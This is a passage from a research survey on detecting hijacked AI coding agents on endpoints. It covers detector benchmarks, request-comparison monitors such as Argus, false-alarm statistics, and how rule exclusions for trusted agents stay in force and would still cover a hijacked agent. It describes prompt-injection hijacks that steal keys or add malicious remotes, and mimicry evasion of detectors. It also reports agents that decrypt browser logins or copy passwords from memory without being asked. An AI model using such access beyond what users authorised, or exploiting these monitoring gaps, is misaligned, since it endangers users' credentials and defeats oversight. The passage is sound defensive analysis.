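Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran a broader test of whether richer features help. They used records of the tools an agent called, which are tidier than endpoint telemetry. One detector used the number of calls to each tool and ten behavioural features, such as session length and the variety of tools. They trained it on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions. Given one hijacked and one harmless session at random, it scored the hijacked one higher 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

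That result shows that hijacked sessions in this collection differ from the others on average, but the difference is too small to be of much use when attacks are rare. With 2 per cent of sessions hijacked, the detector raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. By the precision formula, a hijacked session was only about four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one.

None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a second collection of recorded agent runs. One type of detector had scored 99.6 per cent on the same measure when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo. They found that superficial features, such as fixed attack phrases, could separate hijacked from harmless sessions within each collection, so a high score may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. The two collections differ in their tools,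 attacks and definitions of a successful hijack, and the test cannot show which of these differences caused the failure.

### Forbidden acts or the user's intent

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Hernández and Lo Prete's principle is to "define what should not happen, and detect when it does", without interpreting what an agent intends or sorting prompts into good and bad. Different attacks, such as a hidden instruction or a malicious tool server, can lead to the same event, such as an agent opening a file it should not. A rule about that event keeps working when attackers find new ways to cause it. Many older rules, including those for an outsider's remote command line, also apply to agents unchanged.

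It is hard to decide what an agent should never do. Hernández and Lo Prete themselves say that the range of legitimate agent behaviour is very broad. If their rule against reading sensitive files covered `deploy.key`, it would presumably fire on both the requested upload and the injected one. Excluding such transfers from the rule would suppress both alerts.

In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, all four attacks that the fixed rules missed added a malicious remote to a project, an address to which the agent might later send the project's code. Developers add remotes for good reasons, so no general rule could forbid it. The researchers suggest a special rule for tasks that give the agent no reason to add one. But applying that rule requires knowing the task, so the detector would no longer be judging the act alone.

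Other researchers therefore try to observe the request too. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that captures an agent's exchanges with its model and links them to events on the machine. It matches them using the process tree, the timing, and file names or commands that appear in both. A second language model then looks for threats in the combined record.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that goes further and blocks actions that the request does not support. Argus works in four steps.

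1. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption. It accepts text as the user's request only if the same text arrived through a channel the user controls, such as the keyboard. Words from a file or web page never count, even if the model repeats them.
2. It turns the request into permissions. The agent may read a file that the user names, but may change it only if the user asked for a change. It may also work freely in its project folder and contact hosts on an approved list.
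3. It pauses any operation that could have effects outside the project, such as sending data or deleting an older file. If the permissions don't cover the operation, a second language model compares it with the request.
4. It tracks which programs have handled credentials. These programs need the second model's approval to send anything to a host that the user did not name, even one on the approved list.

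When Argus rejects an operation, it kills only the program responsible, so the agent can continue its task. As in Hardy's remedy, permission to act comes from the person giving the order.

Argus would pause both uploads in the contractor example because the address came from the notes, not the developer. The second model would then compare the upload with an order to send the key in one run and with a request for a summary in the other. It would have enough information to tell the two apart, though it could still misclassify them.

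Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios with four models. Argus cut the attack success rate from 97.3 to 38.9 per cent for GPT-5.1, the most vulnerable of the four. With every model, at least 73.3 per cent of attempts to steal credentials or run the attacker's commands failed, but when attacks came through ordinary files, search results and web pages, only 20 to 46.7 per cent failed with three of the four. This second group of attacks used file reads, searches and web requests, which working agents make constantly. Some attacks in both groups failed because the model refused them, not because of Argus.

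Comparing actions with the request also produced false alarms. Argus raised none in 43 harmless scenarios with two of the models, but it flagged 27.9 per cent of them with GLM-5.2. Those alerts were concentrated in tasks where the agent took its destinations from material it had retrieved, as in the contractor example. Bühler and colleagues found that working agents also do things nobody asked for, and a strict comparison would flag some of those too.

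The two approaches cover different cases:

| Case | Rule against forbidden acts | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent uses a decoy credential | Catches it | Can catch it, since the user did not ask for it |
| A hijacked agent sends a real key to an address that the developer might also have chosen | Treats the requested and injected transfers alike | Can separate them |
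| A misaligned agent changes a live server that the user told it to leave alone | Catches it only if agents may never change that server | Can catch it |
| A developer asks an agent to expose a private application to the internet | Catches it if the company forbids this | Approves it |
| A hijacked agent puts harmful content into a file that the user asked it to edit | Misses it | Misses it, unless it also judges the content |

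Kashyap and colleagues place the last case outside Argus's guarantees because the user authorised every operation in it. The best argument for keeping fixed prohibitions is the case of a developer who exposes a private application, as may have happened on the Mac that Elastic investigated. A detector that allows whatever the user wants would allow that exposure.

How much a company can forbid an agent to do depends on the machine. It could forbid an agent to open any credential file on a server where the agent only runs tests, and expect few false alarms. The same rule would interrupt legitimate work on a developer's laptop, where Sophos saw an agent decrypt browser logins, apparently just to test web pages.

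## How often do endpoint detectors raise false alarms?

A company can tolerate a rule that rarely interrupts legitimate work. Published false-alarm figures range from zero to 99 per cent. CrowdStrike (2025) announced "zero false positives" for its product in that year's MITRE exercise. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst who said that 99 per cent of the alarms in one security operations centre (SOC) were false. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a count of false alarms in a test and the second is the share of a SOC's alarms that were false.

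### Three figures with the same name

Vendors, analysts and testers use "false positives" for three figures.

| Figure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Harmless events flagged, divided by all harmless events | How many of the alerts are false |
| False share of alerts | False alerts, divided by all alerts | How much harmless activity raised no alert |
| False-alarm count | Number of clean programs or harmless actions that a product blocked in a test | How often users run such programs or do such things |

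A detector can have a low false-positive rate, meaning it flags a small share of harmless events, even when nearly all its alerts are false. Broadcom's Carbon Black handles about 1,500 events for every alert, so even if every alert were false, it would flag only about 0.07 per cent of harmless events. Oliver and colleagues had experts label two samples of its alerts, then weighted the results to match the normal mix of alerts. They estimated that between 98.8 and 99.85 per cent of its alerts are false.

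Converting one of these figures into the other requires the detector's recall and the base rate, and SOC figures rarely come with either. A count from a product test is even harder to convert, because the conversion depends on which programs the testers chose and how common they are on real machines.

### Clean programs and staged attacks

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports how many false alarms antivirus products raised on a collection of clean files in a March 2026 test. Kaspersky's product raised 2, Microsoft's 3, Sophos's 19 and Panda's 54. The testers counted multiple flagged files from the same application as one false alarm.

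AV-Comparatives explains that nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files, so a test can only compare products on the same sample. Panda's product is probably more prone to false alarms than Kaspersky's, but the counts don't measure how often users of either will see one. The testers expect most of the flagged files to have no more than several hundred users each. They also took most of the detection names from scans made before the programs ran, so the counts mainly reflect how products classify files. An agent typically triggers rules by what it does with tools already on the machine, and this kind of test barely measures that behavior.

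Tests of business products have similar limits. To earn certification in July 2026, a product had to raise no false alarms on common business software, according to AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026 Factsheet* (2026). A second laboratory, AV-TEST, tested 16 corporate products in March and April 2026 and scored false alarms under "usability" (*16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, 2026). Its method includes visiting several hundred popular websites to see whether the product interferes, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. Vendors can keep lists of well-known files and websites that their products should leave alone, but they can't list every legitimate command that an agent might write.

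MITRE's exercises are more relevant to agents because they test how products react to behaviour. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE added harmless background activity to the 2024 round and tracked false positives. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that William Booth, who manages the exercises, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

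MITRE lists 11 participants in the 2025 round of its ATT&CK Evaluations. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity in one test. For another test, the testers wrote an attack that tampered with the trust settings of a company's login service. MITRE dropped that test because the attack was too difficult to tell from legitimate administration.

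CrowdStrike's "zero false positives" comes from this round. The result is good, but it covers only the harmless actions MITRE chose to stage, and a developer's agent may do very different things. Vendors' summaries also need checking against MITRE's detailed results. Shen and colleagues point out that CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent detection coverage in the Carbanak and FIN7 exercise, although its product raised no alarm for many of the steps.

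### What analysts mean by a false positive

The 99 per cent figure is one analyst's estimate, given in an interview. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, whom they reached through senior managers instead of sampling at random. A lead analyst at a British company that monitors other organisations' networks told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Others gave lower estimates. One survey respondent said that 50 of every 200 alerts were genuine, which would make 75 per cent false. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed.

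Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 per cent consisted mostly of benign triggers, not mistakes by the tools. Their published evidence for this comes mainly from other interviewees. One said a network monitor kept flagging outdated versions of Java, correctly, because many companies had a lot of old Java. The same interviewee also described mistaken alarms at a customer that sold what was apparently a fold-down table. Every sale set off a rule that looks for "drop table", a command that attackers can use to destroy data.

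A better rule could distinguish a furniture order from a database command, but a rule written to detect old versions of Java would match them however it was worded. As with Java, many alerts about agents come from rules that match the behavior they were written to detect. For example, Sophos recorded an alert when an agent decrypted a browser's saved logins.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted alerts at the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. It averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, after the centre had tuned its rules. With help from the SOC's analysts, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

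| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |

The false share of alerts in this table is 49 per cent if only benign triggers count as false, and 99.99 per cent if everything except a successful attack does. The remaining 0.01 per cent, the share from successful attacks, applies to the period with 24,000 alerts a day. It can't be applied to the earlier period's 134,000 to get about thirteen true alerts a day.

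Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01 per cent of the total. An average of two a day would be misleading, because 1,101 of them came from one break-in to a database server in November 2021. The intruder used that server to try 1,069 logins on other machines, and the monitor raised an alert for each. When the intruder scanned 250 outside machines, the monitor raised one alert for the whole scan. If it had grouped the logins the same way, successful attacks would have accounted for about 0.0003 per cent of alerts.

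The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside security companies testing the centre's defences. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up without documenting it. A team of nine that lost track of its own scanner would probably struggle to keep track of what hundreds of developers have asked their agents to do.

Despite all these alerts, the monitor raised no relevant one for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to EDR, because they had access only to the centre's network alerts.

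### Endpoint alerts at one vendor

Oliver and colleagues studied 288 million endpoint alerts from Carbon Black's customers. One large customer received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day over a week. The researchers observed that a limited set of routine command lines causes a large share of the false alerts. They built Carbon Filter, which uses this pattern to remove probable false alerts before analysts see them.

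1. It converts the command line behind an alert into a short digest. Similar command lines have similar digests.
2. It looks for a match among about 16,000 clusters of digests from earlier alerts. In the training data, 1,638 of these clusters accounted for more than half of 102 million alerts.
3. If the alert fits a cluster, Carbon Filter compares 28 features, such as the user's name and the program's reputation, with what is normal for that cluster. It dismisses the alert only if all of them are normal.
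4. If the alert fits no cluster, Carbon Filter scores it by how rare the command line and the pair of parent and child programs have been over the past week. It checks this on the same machine, within the organisation and across all customers.

The evaluation used far fewer than 288 million alerts. Experts labelled only about 10,000, and the test sets contained 120 malicious ones, which the researchers duplicated to reflect how often such alerts occur in practice. In one set, Carbon Filter removed 82.5 per cent of the false alerts and kept every malicious one. In the other, it removed 84 per cent of the false alerts but also 5.7 per cent of the malicious ones. The paper's introduction gives the loss of malicious alerts as "0.1% or less", which doesn't match the result from the second set.

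Removing five out of six false alerts raised the malicious share of alerts from 0.15 to 0.9 per cent in the first set and from 1.2 to 6.8 per cent in the second, so most of the alerts left for analysts were still false.

These alerts also date from before coding agents were common. A command line that an administrator's script repeats every night is easy to cluster, but an agent may write a new command line for each attempt. Carbon Filter would then have to rely more on its score for rare commands, which rates unfamiliar activity as more suspicious.

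### Alerts from AI tools

Fishbein, of the security company Intezer, examined alerts from AI tools. About 73,000 of roughly 16.9 million SOC alerts from many companies, or 0.43 per cent, were related to AI. The monthly number rose by 685 per cent, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein also writes that these alerts grew 18-fold in six months, so the two figures must cover different periods if both are right.

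| Class | What it covers | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure, but no attack | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

The attacks Fishbein confirmed were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. None was a compromise caused by a company's own agent, so the sample can't show how well existing rules would catch a hijacked agent. The sample would also omit any hijacking that raised no alert.

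The labelling is a weak point because Fishbein does not explain who sorted the alerts, how they did it or whether anyone checked their work. The classes also overlap. Fishbein gives an agent running with its permission prompts switched off as the main example of a risk, but also calls this kind of run the largest source of false positives. The coding agent Cursor used a known method for copying passwords out of a computer's memory, probably while trying to fix a fault. Fishbein discusses this under real attacks, although the suggested explanation involves no attacker. If the developer had not authorised it, the agent was misaligned, and Intezer's scheme has no class for that.

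The "AI-related" category is also broad. It includes emails and alerts about employees connecting ChatGPT to company accounts, which have little to do with agents on endpoints.

Fishbein's individual cases show why so many alerts were noise. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. At one customer, a single rule produced 55 per cent of the alerts rated critical. It was reacting to a Windows tool that a developer's agent had used while setting up its working environment.

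Intezer sells a platform that sorts alerts automatically. The platform rated 79.8 per cent of the AI-related alerts benign and sent 5.4 per cent, or about 3,900, to human analysts. The later sorting classed 94.1 per cent as noise, so at least 14 per cent of all the AI-related alerts must have been noise that the platform rated suspicious or malicious.

Fishbein's 94.1 per cent is a false share of alerts and, like Sophos's charts, can't be turned into a false-positive rate.

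### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of agent sessions. Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using an imaginary computer network that produces a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. He acknowledges that these numbers are assumptions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be.

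Recall affects the share of alarms that are genuine much less than the false-positive rate does. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100 to 70 per cent reduces that share only from 67 to 58 per cent. Axelsson doubted that detectors could get down to one false alarm in 100,000 records while still catching most intrusions. He expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them.

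The same calculation works for agents. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and that one of them is hijacked. This hijack rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms a day and about 100 false ones:

precision = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

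Spending ten minutes on each false alarm would take analysts nearly 17 hours a day. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would raise true alarms only from 0.9 to 1.

For an alarm to have even odds of being true, the expected numbers of true and false alarms must be equal. With *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, this means

*f* = *rb* / (1 − *b*) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009 per cent.

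The detector could flag only about one harmless session in 11,000. The answer depends heavily on the assumed hijack rate:

| Assumed hijack rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision | False-positive rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 1 session in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1 session in 100,000 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |

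Confirming that a detector is this good would require a large test. To be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.009 per cent, a company would have to run it on about 33,000 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm. The fixed rules that Bühler and colleagues tested raised none in 25 harmless runs, and Argus raised none in 43 harmless scenarios with two of its four models. Those results are encouraging, but with so few tests, the true false-positive rates could still be hundreds of times too high.

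A rule that examines each program start separately needs an even lower false-alarm rate. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.009 per cent per session would allow only one in about 700,000 starts, for sessions with 64 program starts like the one Hernández and Lo Prete recorded.

A second check on the flagged sessions can help a great deal, because hijacked sessions are much more common among them. In the example, hijacked sessions make up 0.01 per cent of all sessions but 0.9 per cent of flagged ones. A second detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would leave about 0.8 true alarms and one false alarm a day, if the two detectors' errors were independent. Independence is doubtful, because an agent that decrypts browser logins to test a website is likely to trigger both.

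### Ranking alerts

Companies often reduce false alarms by adding exclusions to noisy rules, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that these exclusions can also hide attacks. A SOC can instead keep every alert and rank the most likely attacks first. Risk-based alerting, for example, scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine. Its users report large benefits. One said that its "false positive rate" had fallen from 78 to 48 per cent, presumably meaning the share of alerts that were false.

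Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea systematically. They scored each alert on five signals:

- the severity that the rule's author assigned;
- accumulation, meaning many alerts on the same machine within a minute;
- variety, meaning alerts from several different rules on the same machine within an hour;
- the rarity of that type of alert;
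- irregular timing, since scheduled jobs tend to repeat at fixed intervals.

They ranked the alerts by a weighted average of the five scores and measured the ranking by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Abbasi and colleagues compared hijacked and harmless sessions in the same way.

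Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had a mean AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Uetz and colleagues set the weights for each dataset using the other seven, so the ranking was not tuned on the data used to test it. Variety contributed the most and scored 0.87 by itself. Rarity and irregular timing did not perform significantly better than chance. An ordinary desktop computer could rank about 400 alerts a second on a single processor thread.

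Uetz and colleagues consider a SOC that can review only the top tenth of its alerts. In one dataset, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the combined ranking put 43 of the true alerts in the top tenth, while ranking by severity would put about 29 there. In another, with 51 true alerts and 1,768 false ones, the combined ranking put 50 of the true alerts in the top tenth, while ranking by severity would put about 8 there.

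Even when AUROC is high, most of the top-ranked alerts can be false if true alerts are rare. In the first of these datasets, about 0.5 per cent of alerts were true, so about 95 per cent of those in the top tenth would still be false. That was the lowest share of true alerts in the eight datasets, and the share in one of the others was 98 per cent. At the supercomputing centre, it was 0.01 per cent. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The other came from a company's own servers, with real customers and administrators but a simulated attack.

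The score of 0.92 also depends on a delay of about half an hour, because the method ranks each alert using alerts that came after it as well as before. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity alone. A hijacked agent can send a key to an outsider in seconds, so the better ranking would help analysts investigate the theft but would come too late to stop it.

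The variety of rules triggered may be less useful on machines where agents work. The harmless activity in the eight datasets consisted of office tasks, administration and customers using business software. A coding agent can trigger several different rules in one session with no attacker involved. Codex triggered two while trying to download a Python installer, and several fired on the Mac where Elastic could not tell an intruder from a developer's agent.

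## What happens when noisy rules are silenced for agents?

The usual fix for a noisy rule is an exclusion, which, unlike ranking, stops all of the rule's alerts on the program that keeps triggering it.

### Why maintainers add exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compare adding an exclusion with a rule maintainer's other options. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the program that causes the alerts. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes work and new testing, and often fails because the log record contains nothing to distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule removes the detection. An exclusion takes little work and leaves the rule working for everything else.

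In November 2021, for example, a maintainer exempted a standard Windows program from a Sigma rule that detects programs reading passwords from Windows' memory. The program had kept triggering the rule. Neither the rule nor the repository records when anyone should review such exemptions.

Security products offer milder options too. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* describes four, and uses "exception" for an exclusion:

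| Method | Effect on alerts |
|---|---|
| Tuning the rule's logic | The rule matches fewer or different events wherever it runs |
| Exception | Matching events never produce an alert |
| Alert suppression | The first match produces an alert, and the product groups repeats into it for a set time |
| Snoozing | The product stores every alert but pauses notifications |

An exception lasts until somebody removes it, unless its author sets Elastic's optional expiry date. Excluded events produce no alerts, so an analyst who later investigates a theft will find only the original telemetry for them, if the company has kept it.

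### Advice for coding agents

Sophos found that agents set off rules meant for intruders. It concluded that some rules need tuning for agents known to be good, but that others should keep firing because the actions they detect are risky whether a human or an agent takes them.

The Hacker News gives more specific advice. Execution rules often fire when an agent retries a download or writes oddly formatted PowerShell. A company can narrow these rules by the agent's parent process, its workspace or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download's source. Credential rules should keep firing, since an agent shouldn't get access to every saved password just because a trusted user runs it. If the noise comes from running Claude Code without permission prompts, the company can disable that mode and so remove the cause of the alerts, which the maintainer of a public rule usually can't do.

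Elastic reached a similar view after investigating the Mac whose activity had two explanations. It advises analysts not to automatically close alerts about tunnels, start-up programs or transmitted passwords just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree. Analysts can treat alerts that only record an agent starting other programs as background until something more serious appears alongside them. In line with this advice, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule alerts when AI tools open files containing browser passwords or other credentials, with a narrow exclusion for Claude reading one of its own files on Windows.

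The security company Security Arsenal gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends downgrading or suppressing alerts about credential tools when a verified coding agent starts them. A company that did this might never be alerted when an agent lists saved logins, an activity Sophos considers worth a call from an analyst.

Administrators have found it hard to silence only an agent's harmless actions. In *Cortex XDR*, a thread on Palo Alto Networks' user forum, an administrator wants to hide alerts about an agent's routine PowerShell commands but still detect anything malicious it runs. The only respondent warns that an exclusion based on the alert's name and the agent's location may hide everything the agent does in PowerShell, and recommends matching particular command lines or process chains instead.

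That works well for a script that runs the same command every time, but an agent may word the command differently next time and set off the rule again. Each new variation gives the administrator a reason to broaden the exclusion.

In a forum post headed *FP*, short for "false positive", a user of Rapid7's detection product explains that Claude Code set off a high-priority rule whenever it looked for installed copies of Python. The user excluded commands containing a fixed piece of text that Claude Code adds to its PowerShell commands. They considered also requiring Claude Code to be the parent process, but judged the text sufficient and "zero-risk in our environment so far". Elastic is more cautious about relying on a single attribute. In *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, a rule that protects the virtual machine used by one of Anthropic's agents, it advises against an exception based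 on a program's name alone.

### Nine years of exclusions in Sigma

Companies rarely publish their detection rules, so researchers have studied exclusions in public collections. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 rules from Sigma and from a collection run by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56 per cent of them at least once. For roughly a quarter to a third of the rules, they kept alternating between changes that caught more and changes that reduced false positives. When a maintainer restructured a Sigma rule and the next version undid the change, the median delay was about 4.8 days.

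That delay describes only changes that somebody reversed. An exclusion that a maintainer added in 2021 and nobody ever removed has no effect on it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used the same Sigma histories to follow each exclusion from the day it appeared, whether or not anyone later withdrew it. The histories cover nine years and 8,234 revisions to detection logic. For each revision, they compared three counts before and after:

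- *E*, the number of conditions that exclude events;
- *V*, the number of values listed in those conditions, such as the locations of exempt programs;
- *S*, the number of conditions that select events to detect, ignoring any that match everything.

A revision counted as narrowing the rule if

(Δ*E* > 0, or Δ*E* = 0 and Δ*V* > 0) and Δ*S* ≤ 0.

Counting values matters because a maintainer can lengthen an existing list without adding a condition, as in the password rule. This happened in 31 per cent of the narrowing revisions, and comparing rule structure alone would miss them. The requirement on *S* leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion to keep the extension from misfiring.

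To check the test, one author labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' notes, and could not decide 27 of them. Of the 58 decided cases that the test had classed as narrowing, the labels confirmed 48, a precision of 0.828 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904). The estimated recall of 0.911 is less certain because it depends heavily on the 5,861 revisions where the test found no change to the exclusions, and only 13 of the decided cases came from that group. None of the 13 was a missed exclusion, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 20 per cent, which would mean more than 1,000 missed exclusions in the full group.

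By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Among the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more and 37 with fewer. Growth in the collection doesn't explain this, because the net number of exclusions added per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026. The additions weren't mostly early tuning of new rules either, since the median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion.

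Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Their method accounts for exclusions too recent to have lasted that long. Of the removals they observed, 76 per cent came within the first year.

One rule detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware does just before encrypting files. It gained 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 remain, and a maintainer replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for entire folders of installed software, with a comment that users should replace them with the exact applications they run. About three and a half years later, the public rule still had the broad exclusions.

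Exclusions were about as likely to remain in place whether or not the rule was the collection's only cover for an ATT&CK technique. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only cover, 63 (89 per cent) were still in place, compared with 86 per cent of the 1,268 on rules with some backup. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49), though the test could have missed a modest effect because the first group was so small. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that maintainers usually reconsider a rule because it fires, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt them. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

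A long-lived exclusion may be justified if the harmless program is still in use. The study covers a public collection, and companies may manage their own exclusions better or worse. But companies that adopt Sigma's rules unchanged inherit its exclusions, including those for software they have never installed.

### Which exclusions to review first

The danger of an exclusion depends partly on whether an attacker's program could qualify for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 excluded values that refer to file locations and found that a program without special privileges could match 64.1 per cent of them. Another 33.0 per cent required permission to write to a protected folder.

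They combine this with the breadth of the exclusion to decide where a review should start:

| | Covers one specific file | Covers a whole folder or a broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A program without special privileges can meet it | 50.5% | 12.3% (review first) |
| Meeting it takes special privileges | 18.4% (leave alone) | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5 per cent fall outside these four groups. The criterion reduces the first round of review to 657 values. A program can apply it to a rule's text before anyone deploys the rule. The criterion cannot identify which exclusions are wrong, since that depends on what software a company runs.

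### A trusted agent after a hijack

In Canale and Soulis's terms, prompt injection changes an agent's behaviour but not its identity, which includes its publisher, name and location on disk. An exclusion based on identity therefore still covers the agent after an outsider takes control. If a company exempts its coding agent from a rule about download tools because the agent keeps fetching installers, the exemption also applies when a hidden instruction makes the agent fetch malware.

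This is an inference from how exclusions work. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not examine agents or observe any attacks. Their results support only the claim that such an exemption, once granted, may well stay in place for years.

Their review criterion would also give the wrong result here. It would leave alone an exclusion for one agent's program file in a protected folder, because the exclusion is narrow and ordinary malware could not easily qualify for it. A hijacked agent qualifies automatically because it is the excluded program.

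The Hacker News recommends three ways to narrow execution rules, which would differ in how well they protect against a hijacked agent. Limiting an exclusion by parent process gives no protection, because everything a hijacked agent starts has the same parent as before. Limiting it to the workspace keeps alerts for activity elsewhere on the machine but hides attacks inside the agent's work folder, like the four that Bühler and colleagues' rules missed. Using the reputation of a download's source works better because it depends on where the file comes from, regardless of who requested it.

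Exclusions are already accumulating in at least one rule written to catch hijacked agents. In February 2026, Elastic (2026) published a rule that raises a critical alert when its endpoint product detects something suspicious in a program that an AI tool started. In the rule's instructions, Elastic lists prompt injection and malicious skills as possible causes. The first version excluded four types of detection, three of them about AI tools accessing credentials or setting programs to start automatically. By 25 November, Elastic (2026) had added five more to those four, and the rule now requires at least two different detections under the same AI tool before it raises an alert.

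These changes hide less than an ordinary exclusion would, because the rule only combines alerts that already exist. Analysts can still see each excluded detection separately, but it no longer contributes to the critical alert.

### The cost of refusing exclusions

A noisy rule without exclusions may end up catching nothing because staff ignore its alerts, as Axelsson expected, or switch it off. Elastic's *Tune detection rules*, an older guide, lists switching off rules that rarely produce useful alerts as one way to reduce noise. To avoid noise, the Sigma rule by Roth and Shelton ignores the Windows command prompt as a parent process on every machine, which loses more coverage than an exclusion for one agent would.

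Refusing an exclusion can also stop legitimate work. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that SentinelOne's endpoint product keeps blocking Google's coding agent Antigravity as ransomware. The user's administrators won't exclude the program until its reputation is cleared worldwide.

Microsoft warns that an exclusion creates a protection gap, and advises customers to find the root cause before adding one and to review all exclusions periodically. A middle course is to hide the alerts but keep blocking the actions, as the administrator in the Palo Alto Networks thread wanted to do. That would still stop a hijacked agent from doing whatever the rule blocks, but analysts would not learn that it had tried.

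Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that maintainers have to decide whether to keep it. They would also have the repository warn maintainers when an exclusion affects the only rule for a technique, and require them to justify any exclusion that is both broad and easy to meet. Some maintainers are already this careful. In one revision, a maintainer revisited five exclusions that were meant for web browsers and other specific programs but that any program could have met, tightening three and deleting two.

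## How well does behavioural detection hold up against an adversary?

An exclusion is a gap that defenders leave in a rule on purpose. An attacker may also get past a rule without exclusions by acting in a way the rule's author did not foresee. Researchers have shown several times that this works against particular detectors, though nearly always on machines without AI agents.

### Disguise as normal activity

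Mimicry means making malicious activity resemble normal activity so that a detector accepts it. It first became a problem for detectors that learned normal sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and flagged unfamiliar ones. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* credits the idea to Wagner, who used it to expose the weakness of stide, one such detector.

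Attacks are harder to disguise when the detector records more detail. *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018) describes a detector that also follows the path a program takes through its code. In preliminary experiments, this extra detail exposed some disguised calls that would otherwise have passed as normal system calls. According to the paper, an attacker could still, in theory, imitate the more detailed record.

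Attackers can also evade rules that experts write by hand. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an earlier test by Uetz and others of widely deployed rules for systems that collect a company's logs in one place. In a live company network, the testers evaded nearly half of the rules. An attack that evades one rule may still set off another, so the share of attacks that go unnoticed may be smaller.

### Maps of a whole machine

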